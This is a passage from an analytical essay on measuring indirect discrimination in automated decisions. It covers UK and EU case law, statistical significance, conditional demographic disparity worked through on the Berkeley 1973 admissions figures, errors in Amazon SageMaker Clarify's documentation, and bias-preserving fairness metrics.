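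Langstaff also gave the best practical reason for this rule. If neither the employer nor its staff can identify the feature of a process that produces a disparity, a duty to identify it would be impossible to meet. It would also free the process from "any legal constraint" and let the disparity continue. He compared the problem to smoking. Legislators could restrict the sale of tobacco once they knew that it caused cancer, without knowing which part of the smoke was responsible, although anyone trying to make a safer cigarette would need to know more. Likewise, with an opaque model, the group results are enough to bring a claim, but a developer who wants to remove the disparity has to find its source. Developers are better placed to do this than the Home Office was, because they can change an input and run the model again.

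### Secret pay supplements at Danfoss

The European Court of Justice had dealt with an opaque pay system much earlier, in *Handels- og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark / Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1989), usually called Danfoss after the Danish company. Danfoss paid the same basic wage to everyone in a grade and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and length of service. Employees knew their total pay but not how the company had applied each criterion, so a woman could not tell why a man doing the same work earned more.

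A union of clerical workers first brought a case for two women, one in the laboratory and one in the warehouse, and showed that men in each woman's grade earned more on average. A Danish arbitration board rejected the case in 1985 because the figures covered too few workers. The union then submitted pay data for 157 workers between 1982 and 1986, in which men earned 6.85% more on average than women.

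The Court of Justice held that where a pay system wholly lacks transparency, a woman only has to show, for a relatively large number of employees, that women earn less on average than men. The employer then has to prove that the system does not discriminate, which will require it to explain how it applied its criteria and so make the system transparent. The Court reasoned that without this shift women could never enforce their right to equal pay, because they could compare only average pay. Dawson's *Proving Discrimination* traces today's burden of proof provisions to this concern. The concern led to a 1997 directive on sex discrimination, and the directives on race, sex and other characteristics now contain similar wording.

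Essop and Danfoss can both help a claimant facing an opaque scoring program. Under Essop, the claimant does not have to explain the disparity. Danfoss puts pressure on the employer to explain its system, and an employer that says its supplier won't disclose how the model works would have a weak answer.

The Court also considered the company's criterion of flexibility, which included enthusiasm, initiative and the amount of work done. It found the criterion neutral as a measure of the quality of work. But it reasoned that if the criterion systematically produced lower pay for women, the employer must have misapplied it, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. The Court took a gap in managers' ratings as evidence of a fault in the ratings. An employer who trains a program on such ratings might face the same argument.

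In both cases the claimants had group figures. The union at Danfoss had compiled pay data, and the Home Office had commissioned a report. A job applicant usually has no such figures, and the Meister ruling gives applicants no specific right to demand the employer's records.

### How much chance can explain

Tyzack gave a "0.1% chance" that the gap between white and minority candidates at the Home Office "could happen by chance". Such a figure usually means that if both groups had the same underlying chance of passing, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in a thousand. It does not give the probability that the test was fair.

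The usual calculation for two pass rates divides the gap by the amount of random variation one would expect. Write *a* and *b* for the pass rates of the two groups, *n* for the number of people in each group, and *q* for the pass rate of everyone together. With groups of equal size,

*z* = (*b* − *a*) / √[2*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*]

Analysts conventionally call a gap statistically significant if *z* is above about 1.96 or below −1.96, because equal underlying rates would produce such a value less than one time in twenty. If 20 out of 50 women and 25 out of 50 men pass a test, *q* is 0.45, the expected variation is about 0.10, and *z* is about 1.0. The same rates in larger groups, and a much smaller gap in very large ones, give these invented results:

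| Pass rates | People in each group | Ratio of pass rates | *z* | Probability of a gap this large if the underlying rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 50 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 32% |
| 40% and 50% | 500 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.15% |
| 48% and 50% | 5,000 | 0.96 | 2.0 | 4.6% |

A rule that flagged only statistically significant gaps would flag the two-point difference but not the ten-point difference in the smallest sample. The small employer's results don't establish that it treats both groups equally, because they are compatible with anything from women doing about 9 points better than men to about 29 points worse.

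*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes that a classifier violates statistical parity when the gap in outcome rates is statistically significant. The paper rightly objects that a fixed cut-off treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. A significance test accounts for group size, but it shows only whether sampling noise could plausibly explain the gap. A court also has to decide whether the gap is large enough to matter, and the Court of Justice did not adopt a significance test for that purpose in Seymour-Smith. The size of the gap matters again at the justification stage because, as Lady Hale noted in Essop, a rule that disadvantages the group less is likely to be easier to justify.

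In American law too, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a significant difference is evidence for a prima facie case, but the case also needs a causal link. The paper adds that when tests conflict, courts have to choose between them on the facts.

Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how large a share of a group must get the bad outcome before a test at the 5% level can detect a disadvantage, given the group's size and the overall rate. In a simplified version of this calculation, if a program rejects half of all applicants, four applicants from a small minority would all be rejected by chance about 6% of the time, so even a 100% rejection rate would be inconclusive. If the program rejects 80% of all applicants, even the rejection of all 13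 members of a group would be inconclusive. Combining several minorities, as Pearn Kandola did, makes significance easier to reach, but the result is less specific.

Statistics from a small group can still be persuasive when the pattern is extreme. Ius Laboris, a network of employment law firms, describes a Danish company that dismissed four workers, three aged 61, 57 and 56 and one in their late forties, but none of its 13 employees under 40. The proportions it gives imply that seven employees were 40 or over. Four people picked at random from these 20 would all be 40 or over about once in 138 draws. The Danish Equal Treatment Board presumed age discrimination and, because the company had not explained why it chose those four, awarded the two who complained nine months' pay. Ius Laboris was surprised that statistics from so small a group were enough. The calculation makes the result less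 surprising, although choosing the age cut-off after seeing who was dismissed exaggerates how unlikely the pattern was.

### From the group to the claimant

Even a large and significant gap does not show what happened to a particular person. Section 19 requires that the rule put the claimant at "that disadvantage", the same one the group suffers. The Home Office argued that one cannot know whether two disadvantages are the same without knowing their cause. The employment judge agreed and gave the example of a job that requires excellent spoken English. The requirement might disadvantage minority candidates as a group, but a minority candidate who spoke excellent English and failed for some other reason should not benefit from "a statistical fluke".

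The answer depends on how one defines the disadvantage. The employment judge defined it as a greater likelihood of failing, which on one reading every minority candidate suffers, including those who pass. The UK Supreme Court defined it as failing. Minority candidates fail disproportionately, and a claimant who failed has suffered that same disadvantage.

The employer can still show that the test did not harm a particular claimant, who may have failed because he did not prepare, went to the wrong place or did not finish. Lady Hale treated such reasons as breaking the causal link between the rule and the individual's disadvantage.

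The choice of disadvantage also matters for systems that do more than accept and reject. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) applies the *Equality Act* to selective abstention, in which a system leaves uncertain cases to a human. It argues that being diverted into a less consistent process is itself a particular disadvantage. A claimant whom the human then accepted might have difficulty making that argument, since Lady Hale thought it "fanciful" to suppose that people who do not fail a test have suffered harm from it. A metric based on how often each group is diverted would still include that claimant.

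Suppose a program screens 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and accepts 40% of the women and 50% of the men. It rejects 600 women, 100 more than if it had accepted women at the men's rate. No group metric can identify which of the 600 women account for the 100 extra rejections. The number of women harmed could also be higher than 100, because a different test might accept 150 of the rejected women and reject 50 of those who passed, which is also a net difference of 100.

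Under Essop, each of the 600 can rely on the group figures and her own rejection, and the employer may try to show that something else explains her result, such as an unfinished application. It would have more trouble arguing that she scored so low that she would have failed anyway. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected that argument for an unexplained test, because nobody can assess the argument without first isolating the feature that causes the disparity.

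Her own prospects can still affect her compensation. Langstaff suggested that a tribunal might award little or nothing for future loss to someone who would probably have failed any appropriate test. If the employer did not intend to discriminate, the *Equality Act* also requires the tribunal to consider making a declaration or recommendation before it orders compensation.

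## Conditional demographic disparity and the Berkeley admissions figures

The claimants in *Essop* had group figures because the Home Office had commissioned a study of its own test. Wachter and colleagues want developers of automated systems to produce such figures routinely. Their paper *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, released in 2020 and published in a journal in 2021, proposes a standard statistic for this purpose, conditional demographic disparity (CDD).

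### A summary for judges

In "Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated", Wachter and colleagues argue that no program can decide whether a rule is discriminatory under EU law, because the law leaves the main questions to the courts, which answer them case by case. A court has to decide how far a rule reaches, whom it disadvantages, whom they should be compared with, how serious the harm is and which evidence counts. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality".

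Their examples show that the choice of figures depends on the case. In *Voß*, the Court of Justice did not accept figures showing that most part-timers in Berlin were women, because the contested rule applied throughout Germany. In *Gerster*, figures for Bavaria were enough, because the rule covered only Bavarian civil servants. In *Schnorbus*, the Court needed no figures, because the rule gave preference to job applicants who had done military service, and in Germany only men had to serve.

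Courts could often manage without statistics because the rules they examined looked suspicious from the start. For example, it was well known that most part-time workers were women. Few people have a similar sense of how browsing behaviour or Facebook likes relate to sex or ethnicity, and applicants may never learn that a program filtered out their CVs. Wachter and colleagues therefore expect statistics to become more important, and they want systems to produce these statistics automatically as an "early warning system".

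*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* bases its choice of statistics on paragraph 59 of *Seymour-Smith*, where the Court of Justice described the "best approach" to comparing men and women. The paper calls this approach the Court's "gold standard" and notes that the Court has often failed to follow it. On the paper's reading, a judge must examine both the people a rule disadvantages and the people it benefits.

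CDD measures the size of a disparity, and the judge decides whether it is too large. Setting a threshold in the software would give that decision to developers, and Wachter and colleagues argue that only courts and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make it. They prefer a measure of size to a significance test because even a trivial disparity can be statistically significant in a system that affects millions of people. A simple description of the disparity might also help judges avoid the "battle of numbers" that an adviser to the Court of Justice warned about.

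Developers can also use such metrics while building a system. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on three widely used American datasets about criminal defendants, incomes and law students. They used a training technique that pushes a model towards equal outcome rates, and examined the results with CDD. The technique performed differently on each dataset, and they concluded that whether the outcome is legally fair depends on the case and the justification offered.

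### How to calculate it

The calculation uses the same two shares as the negative dominance test: A, the protected group's share of the people who get the good outcome, and D, its share of the people who get the bad one. Demographic disparity exists if D is larger than A, and its size, DD, is D − A.

The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who share some attribute R, such as the department they applied to. Within that subgroup, A_R is the protected group's share of the people accepted, and D_R is its share of the people rejected. If a graduate school admits 70% of white applicants with a perfect grade average, conditional parity requires it to admit 70% of Black applicants with the same average.

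Strictly, a system satisfies conditional parity only if D_R equals A_R for every possible choice of attributes. No real system would pass, because some subgroup will always differ by chance. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend a weighted average. With *n* people in the pool and *n*_R in each subgroup,

CDD = the sum over all subgroups of (*n*_R / *n*) × (D_R − A_R)

The computer scientists Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders introduced the idea of conditioning in 2013, as conditional non-discrimination, to separate illegal discrimination from differences that a legitimate attribute explains. Wachter and colleagues renamed the condition and turned it from a test into a measure of how large a disparity is. The weighted average comes from a statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), who use it in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* to average acceptance rates.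 Wachter and colleagues apply the same weights to composition shares.

CDD can be calculated without a record of who deserved the good outcome, so it can be used for decisions such as hiring, where nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. But Weerts and colleagues point out that anyone who chooses demographic parity as a metric implicitly assumes that the outcome recorded in the data does not determine who deserves the benefit. Anyone who uses CDD makes the same assumption within each subgroup.

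### Admissions at Berkeley in 1973

For the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study. According to the statistician Peter Bickel, the associate dean, Eugene Hammel, feared the university might be sued. Hammel investigated with Bickel and a data processor, and they published the results in 1975.

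Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, calculated that Berkeley admitted 277 fewer women than it would have if men and women had equal chances of admission, a shortfall too large to be explained by chance. Because each department made its own decisions, they looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, but their combined shortfall was only 26. Six others admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64. Wachter and colleagues write that no department showed a significant bias against women, which overstates the original finding.

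Most later accounts use the six largest departments, which the university identified only by letter. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* gives their totals as 1,198 of 2,691 men admitted and 557 of 1,835 women. The manuscript by Wachter and colleagues has a misprint in the row for department B, with 313 admitted men instead of 353. It raises women's weighted average shares of the admitted and the rejected from 41% and 39% to 42% and 40%, but the difference between the two averages stays at about two points. The correct figures are:

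| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's share of admitted | Women's share of rejected | D − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | 14.8% | 5.7% | −0.091 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 4.6% | 3.7% | −0.009 |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | 62.7% | 65.6% | +0.029 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | 48.7% | 46.7% | −0.020 |
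| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | 63.9% | 68.4% | +0.045 |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | 52.2% | 47.5% | −0.047 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) | 31.7% | 46.1% | +0.144 |

Women were 46% of those rejected and 32% of those admitted, so DD is +0.14. The negative dominance test would not detect this disparity, because women were less than half of the rejected applicants.

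To get CDD, one multiplies each department's figure by its number of applicants, adds up the results and divides by 4,526:

[933 × (−0.091) + 585 × (−0.009) + 918 × 0.029 + 792 × (−0.020) + 584 × 0.045 + 714 × (−0.047)] / 4,526 ≈ −0.02

The minus sign means that, within departments, women did slightly better than men on average.

The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups. Departments A and B admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants, while the other four admitted between 6% and 35%. About 51% of the men applied to A or B, but only 7% of the women did. If each department had kept its overall admission rate but admitted men and women at the same rate, the six together would still have admitted 45% of the men and 30% of the women, a gap of about 15.6 percentage points. The actual gap was 14.2 points, so the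 choice of department more than accounts for it.

Bickel and colleagues compared the admissions process to a school of fish, all the same size, swimming towards a net with two sizes of mesh. If the females all try the small mesh and the males all try the large one, only males get through, even though a fish's sex doesn't affect whether it fits through either mesh.

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell argued that women had been "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded fields with less funding and poorer job prospects. The departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, which fewer women had studied. A conditional demographic disparity (CDD) near zero supports the admissions committees' claim to have treated applicants evenly, but it does not explain why men and women applied to different departments.

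The slight advantage for women comes almost entirely from department A; CDD for the other five departments is −0.0007. In department A, 108 women applied, and their admission rate was 20 points higher than the men's. If both sexes had had the same underlying chance of admission, a gap that large would have arisen about once in 30,000 times. Something other than chance therefore caused it, although Wachter and colleagues treat it as the kind of random fluctuation one expects when few women apply. The figures are not enough to identify the cause. The women who applied may have been better qualified than the men. Bickel and colleagues suspected that many of the departments that favoured women were trying to make up for a long-standing shortage of them.

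### What the number measures

The earlier formula for the gap between two composition shares applies to DD and follows from a little algebra. Let *p* be the protected group's share of the pool, *s* the acceptance rate of the whole pool, *r*₁ the protected group's acceptance rate, and *r*₀ the comparison group's.

The accepted members of the protected group make up *p* × *r*₁ of the pool, and all accepted people make up *s*. The same reasoning applies to the people rejected, so

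A = *p* *r*₁ / *s*  and  D = *p*(1 − *r*₁) / (1 − *s*)

Subtracting one from the other gives

D − A = *p*(*s* − *r*₁) / [*s*(1 − *s*)]

The overall rate *s* is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their size, so *s* − *r*₁ equals (1 − *p*)(*r*₀ − *r*₁). Therefore

D − A = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₀ − *r*₁) / [*s*(1 − *s*)]

DD therefore always has the same sign as the difference in rates, *r*₀ − *r*₁. In an appendix, Wachter and colleagues prove that equal composition shares imply equal rates, and they use this result to argue that their metric meets the Court's standard.

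But the proof covers only the case of no disparity, and "Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" proposes CDD as a measure of how large a disparity is. For that purpose, the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the protected group's share of the pool, matters a great deal. The rates in *Seymour-Smith*, 68.9% and 77.4%, give a DD of 0.108 if the protected group is half of the pool, 0.023 if it is 5% and 0.005 if it is 1%. A member of the group has a 68.9% chance of qualifying in all three cases.

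The Court of Justice warned against this dependence on the make-up of the pool when it rejected a simple count of the people affected, in the paragraph that Wachter and colleagues call the gold standard. Demographic disparity (DD) converts the counts into percentages, but its size still depends on the pool. The claim that DD matches the Court's test is therefore only partly right, because DD and the Court's method identify the same group as worse off but differ on how much worse off it is.

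The claim to protect minorities has a similar weakness. Wachter and colleagues object to negative dominance because it gives minorities less protection because of their minority status. They illustrate this with an employer who refuses to hire men with beards. About 37% of British men had facial hair, and Sikhs were 0.8% of the population of England and Wales. If every Sikh man has a beard, the rule excludes all of them, yet they make up only about 2% of the men it excludes. The rule therefore passes the negative dominance test, but DD is positive because no eligible man is Sikh.

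The rule in this example excludes every member of the group, yet DD is only 0.02. That is as far from zero as the Berkeley figure, which Wachter and colleagues describe as a small bias. DD can also be low when the minority is larger. A rule that rejects an entire 5% minority and half of everyone else has a DD of 0.095. The proportions in *Seymour-Smith*, which the Court of Justice thought too close together to show a considerable difference on their face, would give a higher DD than that in a pool with equal numbers of men and women.

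Splitting a group also makes its disparity look smaller. Wachter and colleagues warn that a company accused of disadvantaging women could divide them into Black women, white women, Asian women and so on, until no subgroup was large enough to fail the negative dominance test. They call this "divide and conquer" and argue that demographic disparity prevents it. It does if a court asks only whether D is larger than A. But composition shares add up, so the DD for women is the sum of the DDs for the subgroups. If women have a DD of 0.108 and a company splits them into ten equal subgroups with the same acceptance rate, each has a DD of about 0.011, which a judge looking only for large values would miss.

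Wachter and colleagues do not propose a cut-off, and they expect judges to consider whether the case concerns a minority. They also recommend showing the composition shares, which contain more information than the difference between them. At Berkeley, the six departments rejected 2.29 women for each woman they admitted, and 1.25 men for each man. Dividing the first number by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.84. This ratio can be calculated from A and D without knowing the size of either group, and if the acceptance rates stay the same, it does not change with the make-up of the pool.

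An odds ratio is easy to misread, however. R Documentation interprets a value of 1.83 as meaning that men were "almost twice as likely to be admitted", but they were about 1.5 times as likely (44.5% / 30.4% = 1.46). It would be simpler to give the judge the number of people accepted and rejected in each group, from which anyone can calculate the rates the Court asked for.

DD also depends on how selective the decision is, because the formula divides by *s*(1 − *s*), which is small when nearly everyone is rejected or accepted. In Berkeley's department F, women's admission rate was only 1.1 points higher than men's, but the department admitted just 6% of its applicants, and D − A was −0.047. In department E, men's rate was 3.8 points higher and D − A was +0.045. In department B, women's rate was 5 points higher, but only 25 women applied, and D − A was −0.009. Ranking these three departments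 by the size of the disparity reverses their ranking by the gap in admission rates.

### Disparities that an average can hide

Averaging across departments can conceal even extreme disparities if they run in opposite directions. Bickel and colleagues demonstrated this with two invented departments, machismatics and social warfare. Machismatics admits 250 of 400 men but only 50 of 200 women. Social warfare admits 200 of 450 women and none of its 150 men. Machismatics admits 50 fewer women than it would at equal rates and social warfare admits 50 more, so the differences cancel when added together.

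CDD does not detect the problem either. D − A is +0.333 in machismatics and −0.375 in social warfare. Each department has 600 applicants, so CDD is the simple average, about −0.02, which is the same as for the real departments at Berkeley. Averaging the absolute values distinguishes the two cases, giving 0.35 for the invented departments and 0.04 for the real ones. Publishing the figure for each department would also work.

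A weighted average can also point in the wrong direction, or at least in a disputed one. DD always agrees with the comparison of rates in a single pool, but that guarantee does not extend to CDD. Suppose a company recruits through two offices with 1,000 applicants each:

| | Women accepted | Men accepted | D − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 41 of 100 (41%) | 459 of 900 (51%) | +0.036 |
| Second office | 265 of 500 (53%) | 235 of 500 (47%) | −0.060 |

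CDD is −0.012, which suggests that women do slightly better. But averaging the acceptance rates, as Freedman and colleagues do, gives 47% for women and 49% for men. The 10-point gap in the first office affects CDD less than the 6-point gap in the second, because few women applied to the first.

Both averages are reasonable measures. The company hired nine fewer women in the first office than it would have at equal rates and fifteen more in the second, so it hired six more women overall, and CDD has the sign one would expect. The averaged rates show how men and women would compare if both were spread across the offices in the same way. A company and a claimant could each choose the version that suits them, and Wachter and colleagues hoped a standard metric would remove that sort of freedom. At Berkeley the two methods give the same direction, although Freedman and colleagues get average admission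 rates of 39% for men and 43% for women, a difference of 4 points rather than 2.

Small subgroups barely affect CDD. A seventh Berkeley department that admitted all ten of its male applicants and rejected all ten of its female applicants would have had a D − A of 1, the highest possible value, but would have raised CDD only from −0.019 to −0.015. Bickel and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in their own aggregate measure.

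Disparity cannot be measured in some subgroups. If a department admits everyone or no one, either D or A requires dividing by zero. If only women apply, both shares are 100% and the difference is zero, however many women the department rejects. Bickel and colleagues left out 16 of Berkeley's 101 departments because no women had applied or no one had been rejected. Dividing the pool more finely creates more of these subgroups. With enough conditioning variables, almost every applicant is alone in a subgroup, with no one to be compared with.

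The obvious remedy is to examine each subgroup separately, but the more subgroups one tests, the more likely one is to find a gap that arose by chance. If 85 departments all treat men and women alike, about four will show a gap that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. In Berkeley's worst department for women, the shortfall had a 0.069% probability of arising by chance in a department picked at random. But Bickel and colleagues found it by searching 85 departments, and the probability that at least one would show such an unlikely shortfall by chance was about 5.7%.

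Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a group separately only if there was convincing reason to suspect a bias before anyone looked at the statistics. Otherwise, they prefer the aggregate. This is sound statistical advice, but it suits an auditor better than a rejected applicant, because the average disparity across a campus can be close to zero while one department turns away women it would have admitted as men. When Bickel and colleagues combined five years of data for each department, they found two with a shortfall of women that was hard to attribute to chance, even after allowing for the fact that they had examined 94 departments. One had admitted 16 fewer women than expected (29%), and the other 40 fewer (7%).

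If a woman rejected by one of those departments brought a claim in Britain today, she would be challenging that department's own way of selecting students. Under the UK Supreme Court's approach in *Naeem*, the pool for comparison would be the people who applied to that department, and the average for the rest of the university would not defeat her claim.

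## Amazon's bias tool: the metric on training data and on predictions

In December 2020, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched SageMaker Clarify, which developers use to look for bias in datasets and machine learning models and to explain a model's predictions (*Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, 2021). Its metrics include conditional demographic disparity (CDD). Sanjiv Das, a finance professor who worked on Clarify, found the proposal by Wachter and colleagues while reviewing the literature. He calls CDD his favourite metric in the product in Amazon Science's *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability*. Chris Russell, who co-wrote the proposal, has since joined Amazon.

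To calculate CDD in Clarify, a user specifies which columns of a dataset contain the outcome, the protected characteristic and the variable that divides people into subgroups. This last variable, called the "group variable" in AWS's *Pre-training Data Bias*, is the conditioning variable. Clarify can calculate CDD before training, using the outcomes recorded in the data (the labels), and again after training, using the model's predictions. The post-training metric is called conditional demographic disparity in predicted labels (CDDPL).

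AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Clarify availability change*, although another page of its documentation gives 30 June. Existing customers can still use the tool, and AWS now explains how to replace it.

### Past decisions and the rule now applied

Suppose an employer has records of 100 women and 100 men who applied for jobs. Its managers accepted 40 of the women and 60 of the men. The employer trains a model on these decisions, and the model would accept 30 of the women and 60 of the men. With no division into subgroups, CDD is the same as demographic disparity (DD):

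| | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women's share of rejected | Women's share of accepted | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (managers) | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.20 |
| Predictions (model) | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 70 of 110 (64%) | 30 of 90 (33%) | 0.30 |

The first figure, 0.20, measures how the managers chose. A woman they rejected could use it to challenge their selection process, but it doesn't measure what the model does. For a woman the model rejects, the relevant figure is the second, 0.30, because it describes the rule the employer now wants to apply.

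Indirect discrimination depends on the effect of the rule, so the employer would have to justify the whole gap between 30% and 60%, even if the model learned most of it from the managers.

Even the metric on predictions may not describe the right people. Developers usually test a model on past cases, but the pool in a legal claim consists of the people subject to the employer's rule. If different people apply this year, or if managers overrule some of the predictions, the employer has to recalculate the metric.

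Both metrics range from −1 to +1. A value of +1 means that the rule rejects every woman and accepts every man, and −1 means the reverse. According to AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, a negative value means that there is no disparity and that the group is favoured, whereas AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)* treats it as a disparity against the other group. The second reading fits the law better, because men can also claim indirect sex discrimination.

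AWS also suggests using CDD to explore how EU and UK law treat direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and objective justification. It makes this suggestion on the page about labels but not on the one about predictions, although a claim against a model would depend on its predictions. AWS words the suggestion cautiously and gives no threshold for illegality, but CDD can't distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, because a model that uses sex as an input can have the same CDD as one that penalises part-time work.

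### The documentation and the code

AWS illustrates the metric with the Berkeley admissions figures, in which women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the accepted ones, and men were 54% and 68%. It describes these shares as if they were rejection and acceptance rates. AWS writes that "the rate at which women were rejected" is higher than the rate at which they were accepted, which happens to be true, since the six departments rejected 70% of the women and accepted 30%. It also writes that men's rejection rate was lower than their acceptance rate, which is false, since the departments rejected 55% of the men and accepted 45%.

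The formula for subgroups has a more serious mistake. For subgroup *i*, AWS prints

DD*ᵢ* = *nᵢ*(0) / *n*(0) − *nᵢ*(1) / *n*(1)

where 0 stands for rejection and 1 for acceptance. AWS defines *n*(0) and *n*(1) as the numbers of people rejected and accepted in the whole dataset. Read literally, the formula therefore subtracts a department's share of all acceptances from its share of all rejections. The protected group does not appear in it.

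For the six Berkeley departments, this formula gives −0.007 for both women and men. If all the subgroups are the same size, the result is always zero, because the subgroups' shares of rejections and their shares of acceptances each add up to one. A company with two equally large offices could reject every woman and accept every man, and the printed formula would still return zero. The version on the predictions page has the same problem, and it also divides predicted counts by totals from the original labels.

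Amazon's open-source code for Clarify avoids this mistake. Its CDD function, in *src/smclarify/bias/metrics/common.py*, compares the protected group's shares within each subgroup, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, and gives −0.019 for the Berkeley data. The same function handles both labels and predictions.

The error on the documentation page matters more now that Clarify is closed to new customers. AWS describes the tool's metrics as "standardized arithmetic" that customers can reproduce themselves, and refers them to the documentation for the exact formulas. Anyone who copies the subgroup formula from that page will compute something other than the intended metric.

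The code gives misleading results when everybody in a subgroup is rejected or everybody is accepted. If nobody was accepted, the protected group's share of the accepted is zero divided by zero, which the code sets to zero. Suppose half the applicants for a job are women and the employer rejects everybody. Women are 50% of the rejected, but the code counts them as 0% of the accepted, so the disparity is +0.5 even though men and women had the same result. If the employer accepts everybody, the disparity is −0.5.

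With very small subgroups, the error can dominate the result. Suppose a model accepts 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, and the conditioning variable is so detailed that each person is alone in a subgroup. Each rejected woman then counts as +1, each accepted woman as −1 and each man as 0, so CDD for women is (70 − 30) / 200, or +0.20. Running the code for men also gives +0.20. Each sex would appear to be disadvantaged relative to the other, which is impossible. It would be safer to leave such subgroups out and report how many people were in them.

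### Metrics that take the labels as correct

A developer who finds a disparity of 0.20 in the labels and 0.30 in the predictions has to choose a target. Removing only the disparity added in training would bring the predictions back to 0.20, while equalising acceptance rates would bring the disparity to zero. Clarify offers eleven metrics for trained models, and AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* warns that they "cannot all be satisfied simultaneously".

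*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) calls a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces every label always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" if such a model can fail it. In the example, a model that reproduced all the managers' decisions would accept 40% of the women and 60% of the men. It would pass any bias-preserving metric but fail demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates.

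The paper's opening example is the algorithm that replaced school exams in England in 2020, during the pandemic. It adjusted students' predicted grades to match their schools' past results, so a very good student at a school with poor results could get a lower grade than she deserved. Wachter and colleagues argue that the algorithm worked as designed and that the problem was that it treated past results as a neutral standard.

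The best-known bias-preserving metric is equalised odds. It requires a model to accept the same proportion of women and men among people labelled "accept", and likewise among people labelled "reject". If a model accepts 90% of the applicants the managers accepted and 10% of those they rejected, whatever their sex, it accepts 36 + 6 = 42 women and 54 + 4 = 58 men. The model satisfies equalised odds, but the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates is still 16 percentage points.

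More generally, if *t* is the acceptance rate among people with the label "accept" and *f* is the rate among those with the label "reject", then under equalised odds

gap in predictions = (*t* − *f*) × gap in labels

Here the gap is 0.8 × 20, or 16 points. Among models that satisfy equalised odds, a perfect copy of the labels reproduces their whole gap, and a model with errors reproduces less of it. The metric would therefore rule out the model that accepts 30 women and 60 men, because no model that satisfies it can have a larger gap than its labels. However, it still uses the managers' decisions as the standard.

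Equalised odds is also hard to check once a system is in use. A bank doesn't know whether the people it turned down would have repaid a loan, and Wachter and colleagues note that it would often have to lend at random to find out. CDD doesn't require this information because it is calculated from the decisions.

They counted 13 of 20 metrics from a 2018 review as bias preserving. Their table classifies only 11 that way without reservation. The other two qualify only if a model can make perfect predictions without using the protected characteristic.

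Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) counts as bias transforming, but this depends on the conditioning variable. Equalised odds is a form of conditional parity in which the label is the conditioning variable. If the employer used the managers' decision as the conditioning variable, which Clarify calls the group variable, CDD would be exactly zero for the model that accepts 42 women and 58 men. Among applicants the managers accepted, women are 40% of those the model accepts and 40% of those it rejects. Among applicants the managers rejected, women are 60% of both groups. Conditioning on a variable that closely tracks the managers' decisions, such as the interview scores they gave, could also bring CDD close to zero.

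### Do bias-preserving metrics need a justification?

Wachter and colleagues argue that using a bias-preserving metric to make decisions is legally risky in areas with a history of unjustified inequality. An accurate model trained to satisfy such a metric will tend to repeat the inequality in its data. A claimant could therefore make out a prima facie case by showing that a significant disparity has existed in an area such as hiring, without gathering evidence about the model itself. The defendant would then have to justify the model.

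They think this would be difficult, because the defendant would have to show that following the labels was necessary, meaning that no less harmful rule would achieve the same aim. A court could regard a bias-transforming metric as a less harmful alternative, because it lets the decision-maker choose which differences between groups to accept.

The paper recommends both kinds of metric for diagnosing a system and does not claim that bias-preserving metrics are illegal. It accepts bias-preserving metrics for decisions where the labels are known to be correct, as with biopsy results, or where the disparity has already been justified in law. It also warns that demographic parity can be harmful. A bank that enforced it without regard to income might lend to people who could not repay, and more members of the disadvantaged group could go bankrupt.

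The argument is strongest when the labels are discretionary decisions. If managers undervalued women, matching the model's errors to their choices does not make those choices fair. But the argument's first step, that past inequality establishes a prima facie case against the model, is doubtful. In *Alcampo*, decided four years after the paper appeared, the Court of Justice rejected figures that covered many more people than the contested rule harmed. General figures on hiring would be open to the same objection unless the claimant could connect them to the model, which may have reduced or increased the disparity.

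The need for justification also comes from the disparity, not the metric. Wachter and colleagues note that their argument applies equally to models trained without any fairness constraint, and that a disparity left by a bias-transforming metric also needs a justification. A claimant rejected by the model that accepts 42 women and 58 men would rely on those acceptance rates, whatever the developer had tried to equalise.

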